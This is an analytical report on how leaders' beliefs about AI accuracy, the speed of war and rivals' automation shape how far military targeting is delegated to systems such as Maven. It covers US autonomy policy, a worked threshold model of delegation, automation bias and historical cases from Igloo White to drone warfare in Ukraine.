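# How leaders' beliefs about AI shape the automation of military decisions

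## What is delegated, who decides, and which beliefs matter

Armed forces have been handing parts of the work of aiming and firing to machines for most of a century. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) traces this shift from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated the release point for the bombardier, through laser-guided bombs and satellite-guided kits that need only coordinates, to target-recognition software for which an operator defines a set of targets and an area. Political and military leaders decide how much to delegate, that is, how much of a military judgement to give to an automated system, which may do anything from proposing an option to acting without approval. They base these decisions on their beliefs about the machines, the pace of war and their rivals. Leaders who trust a system too much will give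 it judgements that it gets wrong, while too little trust keeps people at tasks that the system would do better.

### One strike, from sensor to impact

Palantir develops the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported platform for combining intelligence and proposing targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses public demonstrations, reporting and company documents to reconstruct how a single strike is planned on the system.

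A drone sends back video, and a computer-vision model searches the frames and puts a yellow box around an object it labels as a possible target. So far the software has only sorted images, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. A user then selects the object, and a ranking algorithm recommends aircraft or other weapons that could reach it, listing the time to strike, distance and fuel required for each. The user picks a weapon, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the effects through further sensor feeds.

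In this sequence people choose and act, but either step can be automated. If a commander let the top-ranked pairing of target and weapon go forward unless somebody objected, the software would be choosing. If the order went out with no chance to object, the software would also be acting. A weapon can also choose the target. A guided bomb flies to coordinates that an operator entered, whereas a loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area and dives on what it finds) may pick the target itself.

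Even sorting can affect decisions, since an analyst may never see an object that the model misses. But it is fair to compare this with earlier practice. CSIS recounts that in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed round the clock and nobody watched the footage.

The appeal for commanders is speed and smaller staffs. CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before Maven. That is about one target every 86 seconds, though many people worked in parallel and planners may have chosen many of the targets beforehand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS also says that the speed does not reduce the quality of judgement, but it gives no error rate to support this, and the figures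 above measure only pace and manpower.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and human oversight

Maven, as described, is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts information or recommends actions that a person can accept or reject. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Kahn and Michael Horowitz, both former Pentagon policy officials, distinguish between the decision to start an operation, the targeting process within it, and the use of a particular weapon against a particular target. They place decision support in the targeting process and insist that such systems are not weapons.

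An autonomous weapon system belongs to the last of those stages. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines it as a weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised system can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In everyday talk it falls between the other two, but formally it is a kind of autonomous weapon. Such weapons have existed for a long time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx ship-defence gun, the Aegis naval combat system and the Patriot air-defence missile among those that can, under defined conditions, engage targets without a person triggering each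 shot.

Academics prefer to say that a human is "in the loop" when a person must start or approve each action, and "on the loop" when the system acts while a person monitors it and can stop it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches "in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the operator-supervised one, but the categories don't line up exactly. For example, a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, even if nobody can call it back.

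One product can therefore fall into several categories. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack by itself, and the company has marketed it with an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, the company's chief executive described operators who made the final decision on each engagement, which puts them in the loop. Whether the drone is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends on the procedure its operators follow. The Pentagon's text allows for this, since it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its special review only if they have no mode in which they are intended to function autonomously. The classification therefore depends more on how the user intends to use the weapon than on what the maker built.

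A weapon may change category in flight. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz describes Ukrainian drones that continue without the pilot if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometre. If the pilot had already selected the target, the drone remains semi-autonomous. If the drone selects the target itself from a stored library of permitted targets, it has arguably become an autonomous weapon for the final seconds.

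Israel's Harpy, which hunts radar emitters, shows that whether a weapon is called autonomous can depend entirely on the definition. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, objects to calling Harpy fully autonomous because a person presets the search area and radio frequencies, and the machine cannot change either. Those limits are a good reason to think Harpy is predictable, but they don't take it out of the American category of autonomous weapons. Under the American glossary, a general class or type of target does not count as a "specific target group", and a band of radar frequencies looks very much like a type.

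Analysts disagree about when decision-support software counts as an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to systems that "are not weapon systems", and it relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary to define "weapon system". Horowitz and Kahn read the directive as excluding Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the Pentagon's test concerns the human's role in targeting, not what the system is made of, though officials still picture a drone or a missile when they apply it. By that argument, a software network that found targets and passed them to weapons without a person's decision could be an autonomous weapon, whatever its parts were called. Maven would not meet the test with its present approval steps, but a change of procedure could mean that it did.

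A person's presence at the right point does not guarantee judgement either. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) write in *Beyond Killer Robots* that "meaningful human control", the phrase common in UN negotiations, requires a person to understand what the system is doing, monitor it in real time, be able to step in and answer for the outcome. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) blames the word "meaningful" for much of the deadlock in those negotiations. Kahn goes further and calls the human in the loop a false comfort. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. This is a fair example of a task that a machine does better, but a catapult launch is repetitive and well understood, unlike identifying a target in a city.

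### Who decides

Heads of government and ministers set policy. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 directive, and in March 2026 her successor, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formal acquisition programme in the Pentagon's budget. The chiefs of the armed services buy and distribute the systems. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement that took effect on 1 October 2026 lets every Marine command, including the reserves, use Maven. The earlier licence covered only certain commands on a single secret network.

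Commanders decide how their staffs use the systems the services have bought. They can set the confidence threshold (the score a detection must reach to go forward as a possible target) and how long an analyst has to review each one. Operators then accept or reject what appears on the screen. They may rely on the system more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject its output when it is more reliable than their own judgment (algorithm aversion). But when an operator has only a few seconds for each target, the commander who set that limit has already made most of the decision, perhaps without realizing it.

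Officials can also be wrong about the rules. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". An officer who shared Pelini's belief might never ask for a weapon that the policy allowed him to propose.

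### What Directive 3000.09 requires and leaves open

In June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 text. The text's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. It also sets more concrete requirements. The services must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or prompt the operator for further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

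Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. The main exemptions are for semi-autonomous weapons and for operator-supervised systems that target only materiel while defending bases, crewed platforms or uncrewed vehicles. An autonomous weapon meant to kill people therefore needs review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole procedure in cases of "urgent military need".

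Critics and defenders disagree more about the revision's value than about its contents. Breaking Defense (2023) found that the revision turned a vague process into one officials could follow, with a flow chart and a working group, but added no major limit on development. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on such weapons, cited a 2019 congressional research report, according to which no system was known to have gone through the senior review, and asked who determines that a review is necessary. The revised text only partly answers that question. The working group advises when a service asks it to, and officials must document any claim that a weapon is exempt, but the service that wants the weapon seems to decide first whether it needs a review.

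The larger gap is that the glossary defines "operator" and "failure" but not "appropriate" levels of judgement. The vagueness is deliberate. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level changes with the environment in which the weapon operates. Other standards are just as vague. Tests must give "sufficient confidence", and designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but there is no figure for either. Officials who apply these standards have to decide what they mean, and will do so based on their own beliefs.

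### Three beliefs, and whether they do any work

One belief is about what AI can do, including how often it identifies targets correctly and under what conditions it fails. Another is about how fast war is becoming, and in particular whether it will run at machine speed, which is too fast for a person to assess each decision before it takes effect. The third is about what rivals are automating. A leader can hold any of these beliefs without the others. For example, a leader who is convinced that war is becoming too fast for human judgement, but doubts that AI is reliable, might spend money on hardened shelters before autonomous interceptors.

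All three beliefs bear on a passage in the targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the prediction that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The prediction mentions speed and rivals but not the belief that the systems are capable enough. Without that belief, neither speed nor rivals would be a reason to adopt them, because a fast system doesn't help if it hits the wrong targets.

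Those beliefs may have caused the revision or served to justify it. A belief causes a decision if the official would have decided otherwise without it. It serves as a justification if the official would have decided the same way and cites it to persuade others. Sincerely holding a belief doesn't show that it caused the decision. A general may believe what they say about the speed of war and still have bought the system because the money was available.

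A Joint Staff spokesperson attributed the doctrine to a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and an assessment of the future security environment. If so, the beliefs came before the doctrine and had some basis. But the spokesperson gave this account to a reporter after the decision, and other causes are possible. A new administration had taken office since the previous update in September 2024, and Bloomberg could not establish whether the doctrine incorporated lessons from the Iran war.

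Dated drafts would help show whether a belief shaped a decision or was used to justify it afterwards. If the passage on autonomous systems was added after wargames in which human staffs proved too slow, the belief looks like a cause, but if the passage was there before the wargames, they look like support found later. For the same reason, private records are stronger evidence than speeches, though even an internal memo may be written to win over colleagues. It also helps to find a case in which the belief changed while budgets, suppliers and political leaders stayed the same, and to see whether the decision changed too. Experimenters can create this situation by randomly giving comparable people different information. This establishes cause within the experiment, but the participants' decisions don't put lives at risk as real military decisions do.

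Surveys alone are weaker evidence of how leaders' beliefs affect these decisions. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries in January 2026 and found that those who saw AI as beneficial were markedly more willing to support its military use. The belief may produce the support, or people who favour strong armed forces may come to think well of the tools, and the respondents were not leaders. People who saw greater risks in AI also supported its military use more, which the researchers suggest may be because they regarded it as a strategic necessity. This result casts doubt on the assumption that confidence in AI leads to delegation and fear of it to restraint.

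## How a belief changes the decision to delegate

A leader may delegate because they think highly of the machine or because they think people will be too slow. A simple model of a single decision, with invented numbers, illustrates how each belief affects the choice and how wrong the belief has to be before it does harm.

### The threshold

Suppose a commander must choose whether a person or a machine will judge when to fire on possible targets. A correct engagement is worth V, a wrong one causes a loss of L, and one that comes too late is worth nothing. The person is right with probability h and in time with probability s. The machine is always in time and is right with probability m.

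On average, a decision by the person is worth s(hV − (1 − h)L). The part in brackets is the gain from being right minus the loss from being wrong, and multiplying by s removes the decisions that come too late. A decision by the machine is worth mV − (1 − m)L, which equals m(V + L) − L. The commander should delegate when the machine's figure is higher. Solving for m gives:

m > [s(hV − (1 − h)L) + L] / (V + L)

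Let V be 1, L be 4 and h be 0.95. A decision that a person makes in time is then worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. If people are in time nine times out of ten, the threshold is (0.675 + 4) / 5 = 0.935. If they are in time only half the time, it falls to 0.875.

Both thresholds are below the person's own accuracy of 0.95, so it can make sense to accept a machine that makes more mistakes than the person. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) suggest in *What is Human in Judgment?* that pressure to decide faster could lead officers to delegate to systems "even if such systems are known to introduce errors", and count this as a reason to expect automation bias. But in the model, delegating to such a system is a mistake only if people are quicker, or the machine is worse, than the officer thinks.

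Speed can't justify delegating to a machine that is too inaccurate. Even if people were never in time, the threshold would be L / (V + L), or 0.8, because using a less accurate machine would be worse than not firing. Speed matters less as wrong engagements become more harmful. With L at 9, the two thresholds are 0.945 and 0.925. With L at 19, the threshold is 0.95 however slow people are, because their engagements are worth nothing on average and missing some of them loses nothing.

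This changes if a late decision does harm. The model so far suits an attack on a target that may get away, but not the defence of a ship against an incoming missile. If each late decision adds a loss of 1, the thresholds for L = 4 drop to 0.915 and 0.775. The lower thresholds fit the long history of automatic ship-defence guns such as Phalanx, and they mean a belief about speed should matter much more in defence than in attack.

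### Over-delegation and under-delegation

Suppose the machine's true accuracy is 0.90 and people are in time nine times out of ten. The threshold for delegating is then 0.935, so the commander should keep the person. A commander who believes that people are in time only five times out of ten will put the threshold at 0.875 and delegate. A commander who is right about people but believes the machine's accuracy is 0.97 will also delegate. Either mistake reduces the value of each decision from 0.675 to 0.5.

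Better test data would correct the belief about accuracy, and timed exercises would correct the belief about speed. Overrating the machine's accuracy by slightly more than 3.5 percentage points is enough to change the decision, but a mistake about speed changes it only if the commander believes that people are in time less than about 67 per cent of the time, when the truth is 90 per cent. A belief can also be badly wrong and still lead to the right choice, as when a commander thinks this machine's accuracy is 0.80.

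Now suppose that the machine's true accuracy is 0.97, but the commander believes it is 0.90 and refuses to delegate. The force gets 0.675 per decision when it could have had 0.85, so it again loses 0.175. The losses match because 0.90 and 0.97 are equally far from the threshold. Over 1,000 decisions, the outcomes would be:

| Who decides | Correct | Wrong | Late | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
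| Person | 855 | 45 | 100 | 675 |
| Machine, m = 0.90 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Machine, m = 0.97 | 970 | 30 | 0 | 850 |

Trusting the worse machine adds 55 wrong engagements and 45 correct ones. Refusing the better machine gives up 115 correct engagements and also adds 15 wrong ones. So a commander who refuses out of caution may hit more wrong targets.

Both errors have happened in war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, blames the Patriot missile system's killing of friendly forces in 2003 on false confidence in its ability to tell friend from foe. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and shot the aircraft down. It's hard to tell from the outcome how much of the crew's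 error came from distrust of the system and how much from stress.

The harm from under-delegation can also be gradual and hard to notice. Horowitz gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature. The delay in adopting the newer rifles probably made their army less effective, but no single battlefield accident would have revealed the mistake.

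Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the results are the same. This may be why automation bias gets more attention than algorithm aversion, which they argue can be just as harmful. They point out that under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, which nearly 60 countries have endorsed, states should train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias.

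Whether leaders are more likely to delegate too much or too little may depend on how new the technology is. Horowitz describes an early period when people expect more of a technology than it can do, then a "trust gap" when it improves faster than their opinion of it, and finally calibrated trust, when their reliance on it matches its accuracy at the task. He concedes that some technologies, such as DVD players, skipped the early hype. He also argues that militaries are often conservative about new systems and want them to work, which makes under-delegation more likely. In the model, over-trust is most dangerous when enthusiasm raises the believed accuracy above the threshold while the true accuracy is still below it.

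Two commanders may also disagree about delegation when they agree on all the facts. If people are right 95 per cent of the time and in time 90 per cent of the time, a commander who thinks a wrong engagement is exactly as bad as a correct one is good will delegate only to a machine that is more than 90.5 per cent accurate. A commander who thinks a wrong engagement is nine times as bad as that will require more than 94.5 per cent. Only the first will delegate to a machine that is 92 per cent accurate. Testing will not settle their disagreement, because it is about how much a wrongful death matters. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), which analyses how much a person contributes to the outcome when working with an automated system, warns that operators and designers may also value outcomes differently.

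### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model uses a single number for the machine's accuracy, but a leader may be given a different one. Suppose a machine looks at 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are hostile, and classifies 97 per cent of each group correctly. It will flag about 48 or 49 hostile vehicles and 28 or 29 harmless ones. A briefer could truthfully say that the machine is 97 per cent accurate, but if the force fired on every vehicle the machine flagged, only 63 per cent of the engagements would be correct, which is far below the threshold. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out an expected-value test for deciding whether to give a detection task to a person or to automation. The test avoids this problem by requiring separate rates for misses and false alarms, as well as the prior probability of a failure.

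Accuracy also depends on conditions. Suppose the machine is right 97 per cent of the time in conditions like those of its training and 70 per cent elsewhere. If a tenth of engagements happen in unfamiliar conditions, its overall accuracy is 94.3 per cent and delegation is just worthwhile. Delegation stops being worthwhile once the unfamiliar share passes about 13 per cent. Horowitz notes that algorithms mostly work poorly outside the context they were built for and that adversaries have reasons to corrupt the algorithms' training data. Designers of a missile-warning algorithm would face the problem of unfamiliar conditions from the start, because there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from and they would have to train it on simulated ones.

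Delegating only in familiar conditions would be better. If a tenth of engagements are unfamiliar, this raises the average value from 0.715 to about 0.83, provided that someone can recognise the unfamiliar cases and that people handle them as well as before. Those assumptions may be too optimistic. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) warned that automating industrial processes may add to the problems with human operators instead of removing them, and discussed the usual practice of leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. A person who takes over only when things go wrong gets the hardest cases and may have had little recent practice.

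Leaders may also believe that a person is making the decision when that person only appears to review it. Jungherr and colleagues note that time pressure and complexity can make human oversight more formal than meaningful. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, a study of how such systems affect human control, traces the loss of control to three separate causes: opacity weakens the reviewer's understanding, volume reduces the time to think, and irreversibility removes the chance to stop the action. Training a reviewer who still has only four seconds per target therefore fixes only part of the problem.

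Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and a reviewer never blocks a correct engagement but approves a tenth of the engagements they allow, right or wrong, too late. The reviewer must catch 62.5 per cent of the machine's errors for the pair to do as well as an unaided person. If the reviewer catches fewer than about 14 per cent, the pair does worse than the machine alone, because the harm from delay outweighs the benefit of the few corrections. A reviewer who approves everything instantly causes no delay, but then the machine is making the decision, even if the procedure assigns it to the reviewer.

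A more accurate machine may make the reviewer less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. In the example above, if the machine's accuracy rose from 0.90 to 0.95 but the reviewer went from catching four-fifths of its errors to catching none, the value of each decision would fall from 0.738 to 0.675. A reviewer who agrees with the machine isn't necessarily careless, though. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* shows that someone working with a reliable system should need less evidence of their own to fire when the system indicates a target, and more when it doesn't.

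Errors that are tolerable in a single decision can add up. In a campaign of 1,000 engagements, about the number of targets that US forces struck on the first day of the 2026 Iran war, the mistaken delegation would reduce total value by 175. But automation may also allow more engagements. If the less accurate machine doubled the number, its total value would be 1,000, compared with 675 for people, and it would make 200 wrong engagements instead of 45. A leader could defend choosing the machine only if the extra targets mattered as much as the original ones.

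*An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* reports a civilian version of this trade-off. In an experiment on closing valves with a robot, the fully automated mode took 105 seconds on average, compared with 236 seconds for the slowest manual mode. The automated modes made more errors while turning the valves, partly because they could attempt closures much faster. Unlike a failed valve closure, a wrong strike cannot be corrected by trying again.

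Errors may also occur together. A thousand independent decisions at 90 per cent accuracy would produce around 100 errors, give or take 20. If every copy of the machine shares a flaw that makes all its decisions wrong on one day in ten, the long-run average is the same, but the machine will look perfect on the other nine days.

Averages are least useful for losses such as escalation. Suppose each wrong engagement has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war, with a loss of 100,000. This adds only 10 to the expected loss from an error and raises the threshold from 0.935 to about 0.948. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, neither the person nor a machine with an accuracy of 0.97 should fire at all. A leader can't learn from experience which figure is right, because even a hundred wrong engagements without a war would only be good evidence that the chance is below about 3 per cent. An average is also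 a poor guide because a state that loses a nuclear war can't recover its losses in later engagements.

In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer might defer to an AI system, or that a state that trusted the system completely might remove the officer. He therefore suggests that slightly too much doubt could be a useful hedge in missile detection, even if the algorithm works. This is a sensible exception to calibrated trust, but it doesn't justify distrusting machines in general. An accurate algorithm might also expose a false alarm and give leaders more time, and leaders who doubted it too much would lose that benefit.

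Escalation can also begin without an error, and making the machine more accurate would not remove that risk. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), which Horowitz wrote with Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, argues that autonomous systems could speed up conventional war and that states may react dangerously to the faster pace.

### Why false beliefs last

The model doesn't explain why a commander would go on believing something false. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) argues that decision-makers tend to fit new information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous or they are confident in the theory. He cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards that were the wrong colour for their suit, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. He developed the subject in his 1976 book, *Perception and Misperception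 in International Politics*, where he tests such ideas on European diplomatic history.

Jervis did not think that this habit was always irrational. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a machine's accuracy is 0.97 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.90. The machine then makes one error in ten engagements. By the rules of probability, the officer should still be about 84 per cent sure of the higher figure, because one error in ten is not especially rare even for a machine that accurate. If the officer can blame the error on a bad sensor, the belief may hardly change. As Jervis puts it, "Too little rigidity can be as bad as too much", though he thought decision-makers more often erred by being too closed to new information.

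He also warned against assuming that people who turned out to be right had been more open-minded. In his account, Churchill fitted each Nazi action into his existing view much as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's view happened to be correct. An official who predicted early on that AI would transform targeting, or one who predicted that it would fail, could likewise turn out to be right without having been more open-minded.

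Jervis wrote about how states judge one another's intentions, which are harder to measure than a machine's error rate. His argument should therefore apply more to guesses about the pace of a future war than to results from a well-designed test. It probably also applies to wartime strikes, after which nobody may be able to establish who was in the building that was hit. Jervis adds that leaders may voice fewer doubts than they have because effective leadership requires it, so speaking confidently is only weak evidence that they are confident.

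### Risks that accurate beliefs would not remove

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, because both categories focus attention on the last person or system in the causal chain. They want analysts to also examine the incentives and competition that make a harmful choice likely. They argue that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk.

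An Uber self-driving car was involved in a fatal crash in 2018. Investigators found that its vision system, which commentators had first blamed, had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that too much braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. A more accurate estimate of how well the vision system worked would not have changed those incentives. Military staff who want to keep a programme from being cancelled could face similar pressure.

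Zwetsloot and Dafoe also mention the argument that railway timetables helped cause the First World War by forcing European states into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On this account, the railways made war more likely even though they worked as intended. Historians dispute how much the railways mattered.

The threshold model has only one decision-maker, so it treats the time available to people as fixed, even though a rival's decision to automate might shorten it. Two governments could each apply the formula correctly and both end up worse off. The model also assumes that beliefs cause decisions, so it can't be evidence that they do. An observer also can't infer the belief from the decision, because a commander who delegates may overrate the machine, underrate people or care less about wrong engagements.

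## The belief that war is moving too fast for human judgement

A mistaken belief about the pace of war can do as much harm as a mistaken belief about AI. Military writers have predicted for more than fifty years that machines would set that pace. Early writers expected machines to help commanders decide in time, while later ones expected commanders to give up most decisions to machines.

### Westmoreland and the sensors in Laos

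General William Westmoreland commanded US forces in Vietnam until 1968 and then became the Army's chief of staff. In an October 1969 speech, *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted that data links, computers and automated fire control would let the Army find, track and target enemy forces almost instantly. He expected the first shot to hit nearly every time and the Army to need fewer troops to pin the enemy down. He thought "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield".

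He complained that the Army in Vietnam had plenty of firepower and helicopters but couldn't find the enemy. He wanted the system to help a commander make "sound and timely decisions", but he did not claim that people thought too slowly.

The sensors Westmoreland was counting on were already in use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004) traces them to 1966, when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam and wanted another way to stop its supplies from reaching the South. University scientists proposed a barrier of mines and sensors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it, and so did Westmoreland, who called it "a noble idea" but "also highly theoretical". McNamara went ahead anyway. In early 1968 the sensors tracked enemy troops around the besieged base at Khe Sanh so well that even the Marines, who had disliked the barrier, praised them. This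 may be why Westmoreland was so much more hopeful a year later.

His speech therefore can't explain the purchase of the sensors, which followed from a civilian's belief that bombing had failed. He announced two smaller changes, a test facility at Fort Hood in Texas and a general to coordinate the Army's work on such systems.

Igloo White, the part of the barrier in Laos, was fast. Aircraft dropped some 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of supply routes to the South, most of which detected either sound or ground vibrations. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available matched them to a map of the trail. Analysts worked out where a convoy was heading and when it would get there, and strike aircraft could arrive within five minutes. Because the sensors couldn't locate individual trucks precisely, the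 crews bombed the area around them.

It was much harder to tell whether the bombing worked. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Senate staff objected that this was more trucks than the US embassy believed North Vietnam had, while the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 per cent. An Air Force historian later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam imported, which makes them possible but doesn't confirm them.

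The North Vietnamese also learned to fool the sensors by driving animals up the trail and hanging buckets of urine in the trees. In 1972 their tanks travelled the whole length of the trail undetected. An Air Force analyst, C. V. Sturdevant, told his commander that the sensors had covered only the roads the Americans knew about. The surveillance equipment had cost about $1.7 billion, and it let the Air Force respond very quickly, but to incomplete information. The automated battlefield that Westmoreland had expected within ten years did not exist by 1979.

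### From the revolution in military affairs to hyperwar

American strategists returned to the idea in the 1990s under the name "revolution in military affairs". Soviet officers had argued in the 1980s that sensors linked to long-range precision weapons would transform war, and the quick victory over Iraq in 1991 seemed to prove them right. In *Network-Centric Warfare* (1998), Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka predicted that networked forces would gain "speed of command" and could shut down an enemy's options before it could react. They expected people to remain in command, but with far better information.

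The Army's Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles, drones and sensors, came closest to turning this belief into equipment. The vehicles had lighter armour because their crews were supposed to know where the enemy was and shoot first. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the vehicles in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion on the programme. He said the design did not reflect the lessons of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, where better information had not made up for thinner armour.

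The 2003 invasion of Iraq was a fairer test of the belief. US forces reached Baghdad in about three weeks, as the theory suggests, and then fought an insurgency for years. Strikes on Iraqi leaders were among the fastest of the war, but they failed because the intelligence was too poor. On 7 April a bomber hit a building in Baghdad where Saddam Hussein was thought to be, about 12 minutes after its crew received the coordinates. He survived and civilians died. Human Rights Watch, in *Off Target* (2003), counted 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders and found that none had killed its intended target.

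In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, went much further than Cebrowski. Their article "On Hyperwar" uses Air Force Colonel John Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which describes how fighters try to out-think each other. American Security Project quotes their definition of hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from that loop, so that each cycle takes almost no time. Husain and Allen have also predicted that people will make few decisions in "the vast majority of processes" that war requires, a prediction that covers far more than targeting.

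Their evidence was thin for so broad a claim. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes an article built on vignettes of autonomous swarms. These can help readers imagine such a war, but they don't show that it is likely. Husain also had a commercial interest in the prediction, though that doesn't make it wrong.

The idea reached officials. *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021) presented it to a Pentagon programme and urged the United States to adopt safer and more explainable AI. Pentagon purchases that resulted from the idea are harder to identify. Project Maven, which produced the Maven Smart System, began with a memo that Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed in April 2017, a few months before the hyperwar article appeared. According to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), the memo's stated aim was to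 "maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". This aim reflects a belief about rivals that doesn't depend on commanders being too slow.

Chinese officers were making a similar prediction at about the same time. Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, after which the human brain could no longer keep up and commanders would have to hand much of their authority to machines. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) brought this writing to English-speaking readers and linked some of the Chinese interest in AI to the AlphaGo program's 2016 victory over a champion Go player. Go is a poor model for war because both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can practise millions of times before a real match.

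China's 2019 defence white paper was more cautious than Chen, describing intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 343 AI-related contracts in Chinese military purchasing records from 2020. Many were for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis or predicting when equipment would need maintenance. An army might want all of these without expecting a singularity. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its officers have not been able to test Chen's view in one.

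### The drone war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has come closer than any earlier war to the battlefield Westmoreland described. Drones watch the front almost constantly, and troops who show themselves may come under attack within minutes. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (2024), Paul Scharre took the drones' growing autonomy as a sign that the pace of combat could eventually exceed human control.

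Very few of these drones seem to have been even partly autonomous. According to Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, out of nearly 2 million drones in all, or about half of one per cent. For 2025, the defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The software company Auterion planned to send Ukraine 33,000 AI guidance kits that year, or one for every 136 of those drones. Other companies supply similar guidance, so the share of drones with it was probably higher.

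The share of attacks in which software picked the target is likely to be smaller still. A pilot still selects the target on most of the guided drones, so they remain semi-autonomous. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that one Ukrainian unit had used small swarms, typically of three drones, more than 100 times, but people still set the target. Kahn and colleagues list Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva among decision-support systems in a May 2026 paper. Neither army publishes a count of autonomous attacks, and the number may have grown quickly in 2026, so these figures show only that pilots still flew the drones in most drone attacks in 2025.

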